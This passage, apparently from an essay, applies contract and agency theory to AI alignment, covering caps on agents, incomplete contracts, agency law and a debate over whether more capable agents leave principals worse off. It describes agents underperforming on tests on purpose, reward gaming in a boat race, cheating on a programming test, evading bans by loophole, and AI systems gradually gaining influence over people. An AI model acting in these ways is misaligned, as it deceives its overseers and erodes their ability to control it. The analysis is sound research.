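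The board's assignment can still work if only one type of agent can pretend to be the other. If the reckless agent is more able, it can pass for the careful agent, but the careful agent can't pass for it, so there is no loop to check. A reward of 8 for taking the small fund keeps the reckless agent honest, and the careful agent can't claim it. But this works only if the agent wants the reward when it decides what to reveal, and a board that can only grant or withhold permissions has no such reward to offer.

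Bergemann and colleagues study that situation with caps, in a model like the earlier one where the manager knew the right holding of a risky asset but wanted too much. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of agent. The less able one can manage a holding of at most 0.9 and wants 0.1 more than is right. The more able one can manage any holding and wants 0.4 more than is right. A board that could tell them apart would set caps of 0.9 and 0.6, for an average loss of 0.042. If it relied on a test instead, the more able agent would do badly on purpose to get the looser cap, raising the average loss to 0.055. The board does best by skipping the test and giving both agents a cap of 0.71, for an average loss of 0.047.

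If we swap the biases, the more able agent gets the looser cap, so it has no reason to hide its ability, and the less able agent can't fake the ability it would need to get that cap. The board gets 0.042, the same as with full knowledge. In general, Bergemann and colleagues find that testing is as good as full knowledge when bias falls with ability, and useless when bias rises with ability.

### Alignment and interpretability

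They use the same model to ask what it is worth to understand an agent. Now every agent can take every action, so no test separates one type from another, and the designer knows only the average bias and how widely the bias may vary around it. Bergemann and colleagues call a low average *alignment* and a small spread *interpretability*. Let *m* be the average and *s* the standard deviation. With no limits on the agent, the expected loss is *m*² + *s*². If no possible bias is too large, the designer can do no better than a single cap at

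$$1-\sqrt{m^2+s^2}.$$

The table gives results calculated from their formulas for an agent whose bias is equally likely to be *m* + *s* or *m* − *s*.

| Average bias | Spread | Best cap | Loss with no limits | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.0293 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.0332 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.0747 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.170 | 0.0726 |

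The cap depends only on the sum *m*² + *s*², so alignment and interpretability are interchangeable in setting it, but each makes the other more valuable in raising the payoff. A well-aligned agent gets more freedom, so unpredictable use of that freedom does more damage. At an average bias of 0.4, the wider spread even reduces the loss, because the cap restrains the agent if its bias is large, and the designer still benefits if the bias is small.

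That last result compares training methods that leave different spreads of bias around the same average. It doesn't mean that a designer is better off not knowing the agent's bias. A designer who could examine the finished agent and find out whether its bias was 0.3 or 0.5 would adjust the cap to suit, and the loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687.

The trade-off arises when training that lowers an agent's average bias also makes the agent harder to predict. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, a designer who sets no limits should choose training that leaves an average bias of about 0.31 with a spread of 0.11. A designer who will use the best cap should accept a less predictable agent, with an average bias of about 0.28 and a spread of 0.20. They kept the model simple on purpose, and a single number describes an agent's aims only crudely, so the direction of these effects matters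 more than their size.

### The gaps that law and custom fill

A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this example to explain *incomplete contracts*, which leave some situations uncovered. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, planning ahead takes time and effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

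Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same causes behind faulty reward functions as behind incomplete contracts. They regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, and think designers should plan for rewards to be wrong somewhere. In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets without finishing the race.

Their main example is a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't include vases. A person working on the same terms would walk around it. The person's written contract doesn't mention vases either, but it comes with implied terms. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign,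 so the employer can leave a lot out of the written contract.

A designer can't solve the problem by adding a rule about vases, or even one against disturbing things. The boxes may hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase may be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI agents to predict, as people do, what the community would condemn in the circumstances and count that against an action. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, because norms belong to groups.

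Their proposal requires an agent to predict what people will object to and to give that prediction enough weight. Language models have made the first part much easier since 2018, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people approve and condemn things. They can usually predict, for example, that people will object to a broken vase. Giving that prediction enough weight is a separate problem. The agents that cheated on the faulty programming test didn't have to fill a gap in their instructions, which forbade cheating.

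Human and AI agents may respond differently when a principal bans an action. A human manager who is forbidden to buy a sanctioned company's shares will usually understand that a derivative tracking the share price is forbidden too. An AI agent may understand this equally well and still buy the derivative if its training rewarded profit and never penalised that kind of evasion.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also revive the idea of selling the project to the agent. A system that labels photographs for a social network could have a reward that reflects the company's revenue and publicity, both of which suffer when a label offends people. This broadens the objective but, like the earlier sale, leaves out any harm that the figures don't reflect.

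For agents that might resist control, they suggest looking at how readily an agent asks for human input. An agent loses more from being overruled the further its aims are from the principal's, so willingness to ask could be a sign of good alignment. But they acknowledge that an agent could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with the principal.

### What agency law can supply

The common law of agency is a large stock of implied terms for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt asks what it would require of an AI agent with the instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to treat customers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, fills some of the gaps:

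- The agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the job.
- It must stay within its authority, interpret its instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant.
- It must be loyal, so it can't profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information.
- It can appoint subagents only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency.

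These duties suit a principal who cares about conduct, because most of them apply whether or not a breach reduces profits. For example, a manager who buys the forbidden asset to help a friend is disloyal even if the fund gains.

These duties are harder to apply to software. Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent, so at present the duties are a model for designers to follow and don't bind the AI. A duty to disclose what the agent knows requires a way to establish what an AI agent knows, which Kolt describes as an open scientific question. A duty of loyalty must also specify whom the agent should be loyal to. Companies build these agents for profit, and Kolt doubts that the agents are loyal to their users by default.

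The law also relies on deterrence. A human agent behaves well partly because a court can award damages afterwards, but an AI agent has nothing to lose. Kolt adds that the law mainly targets disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. A customer service agent that misstates a company's refund policy, for example, has no motive that a penalty could change.

Like an AI agent, a corporation doesn't feel shame or go to prison, but the law governs corporations by acting on the people who own and run them. The companies that build AI agents care about money and reputation, and could train their agents with both in mind. Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with visibility and inclusivity. Where the developer is liable, the developer becomes the agent whose conduct the law has to influence, and contract theory fits a company much better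 than a model.

### Do more capable agents make matters worse?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. In that future, the systems pursue whatever people can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read this as a prediction that principals will end up worse off as their agents become more capable, because the agents will take so much for themselves.

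Hanson's post argues that research on agency does not support the claim that more capable agents leave their principals worse off. If an agent produces twice as much, it is natural to expect the principal to lose about twice as much, so a principal who used to get 90 out of 100 would get 180 out of 200. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as agents can be, and the losses in these models are still typically modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones. On this view, people who think AI is different should have to show why.

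Carlier and Davidson reviewed the literature to see whether it settles the matter. They also asked Christiano, who didn't expect AI agents to earn unusually large *agency rents*, the economists' term for what an agent earns beyond the least it would accept. The agent's gain of 7 under the weaker inspection was such a rent. In Christiano's account, AI agents earn ordinary rents, these add up to a large share of influence over the future, and the harm comes later. Contract models calculate the rent but don't cover what the agent does with it. For example, if an employee spends the wages on a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss doesn't count as an agency rent.

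It is unclear whether AI agents would earn rents. In the comments on the review, Wei Dai asked why hidden actions should produce rents, since a principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer doesn't have to give the agent anything extra. In the inspection example, the rent came from limited liability. An agent that controls money or computing power might collect something it could save, but an agent whose only reward is a number in a training program does not.

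The more serious objection to Hanson is that the models nearly always assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they leave out the danger that the agent will find one the principal hasn't thought of. In the shortcut example, an agent that isn't clever enough to find the shortcut works honestly for a bonus of 4 per success, and the principal nets 7 − 2.8 = 4.2. A cleverer agent finds the shortcut and gains 1.8 from it, compared with 0.8 from honest work. If the principal knows about the shortcut and can flag 60% of cases, it changes the contract and still nets 4.2. If the principal has never thought of the shortcut, it nets 4.2 − *D*, where *D* is the harm done, and the model sets no limit on *D*.

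Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, even after consulting several contract theorists. A few models have principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options, but their results follow almost directly from their assumptions. In one, an employer doesn't know that a worker can boost short-term results in ways that hurt later ones, and the worker does so. Such a model can't show how likely the principal is to overlook something disastrous. Carlier and Davidson also warn that small changes in the assumptions of agency models often completely change the conclusions, so results about managers and workers may not carry over to AI.

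Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, objects that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. On this view, Hanson's argument depends on courts or rivals being able to restrain AI agents too. Carlier and Davidson think courts or rivals often will be able to, except when AI becomes powerful very quickly, because people would soon stop using agents whose contracts they couldn't enforce. For extreme cases, they suggest studying military security instead of contracts, because guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were protecting.

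Hanson replied in the comments that ordinary principals are unaware of things all the time, so economists would have had good reason to add unawareness to their models if models without it failed to explain real agency problems. He added that the theory of supply and demand also follows directly from its assumptions, and people find it useful. Carlier and Davidson accepted that an AI agent much more intelligent than its principal would depart from past experience, which counts against the scenario. But they thought a sudden and very large gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to unawareness on a new scale.

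Hanson is right that a theory can be useful even if its assumptions don't always hold. But the modest losses in the existing models are weak evidence about an agent with options its principal hasn't imagined, because the models exclude such options. Bergemann and colleagues partly address this. Their principal doesn't know which actions the agent can take, but has a complete list of the actions that any agent might take. Their results on caps also suggest that the dispute has no general answer, since a more able agent may deserve more or less freedom, depending on how its aims change as its abilities grow.

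A principal who can't list the harmful actions may still be able to list the acceptable ones and forbid everything else. Carlier and Davidson doubt that research on permitted actions can reassure anyone here, because it assumes that the agent will stay within the limits, which is uncertain when the agent is very capable. Such a list is also likely to rule out more good actions as the agent becomes more capable.
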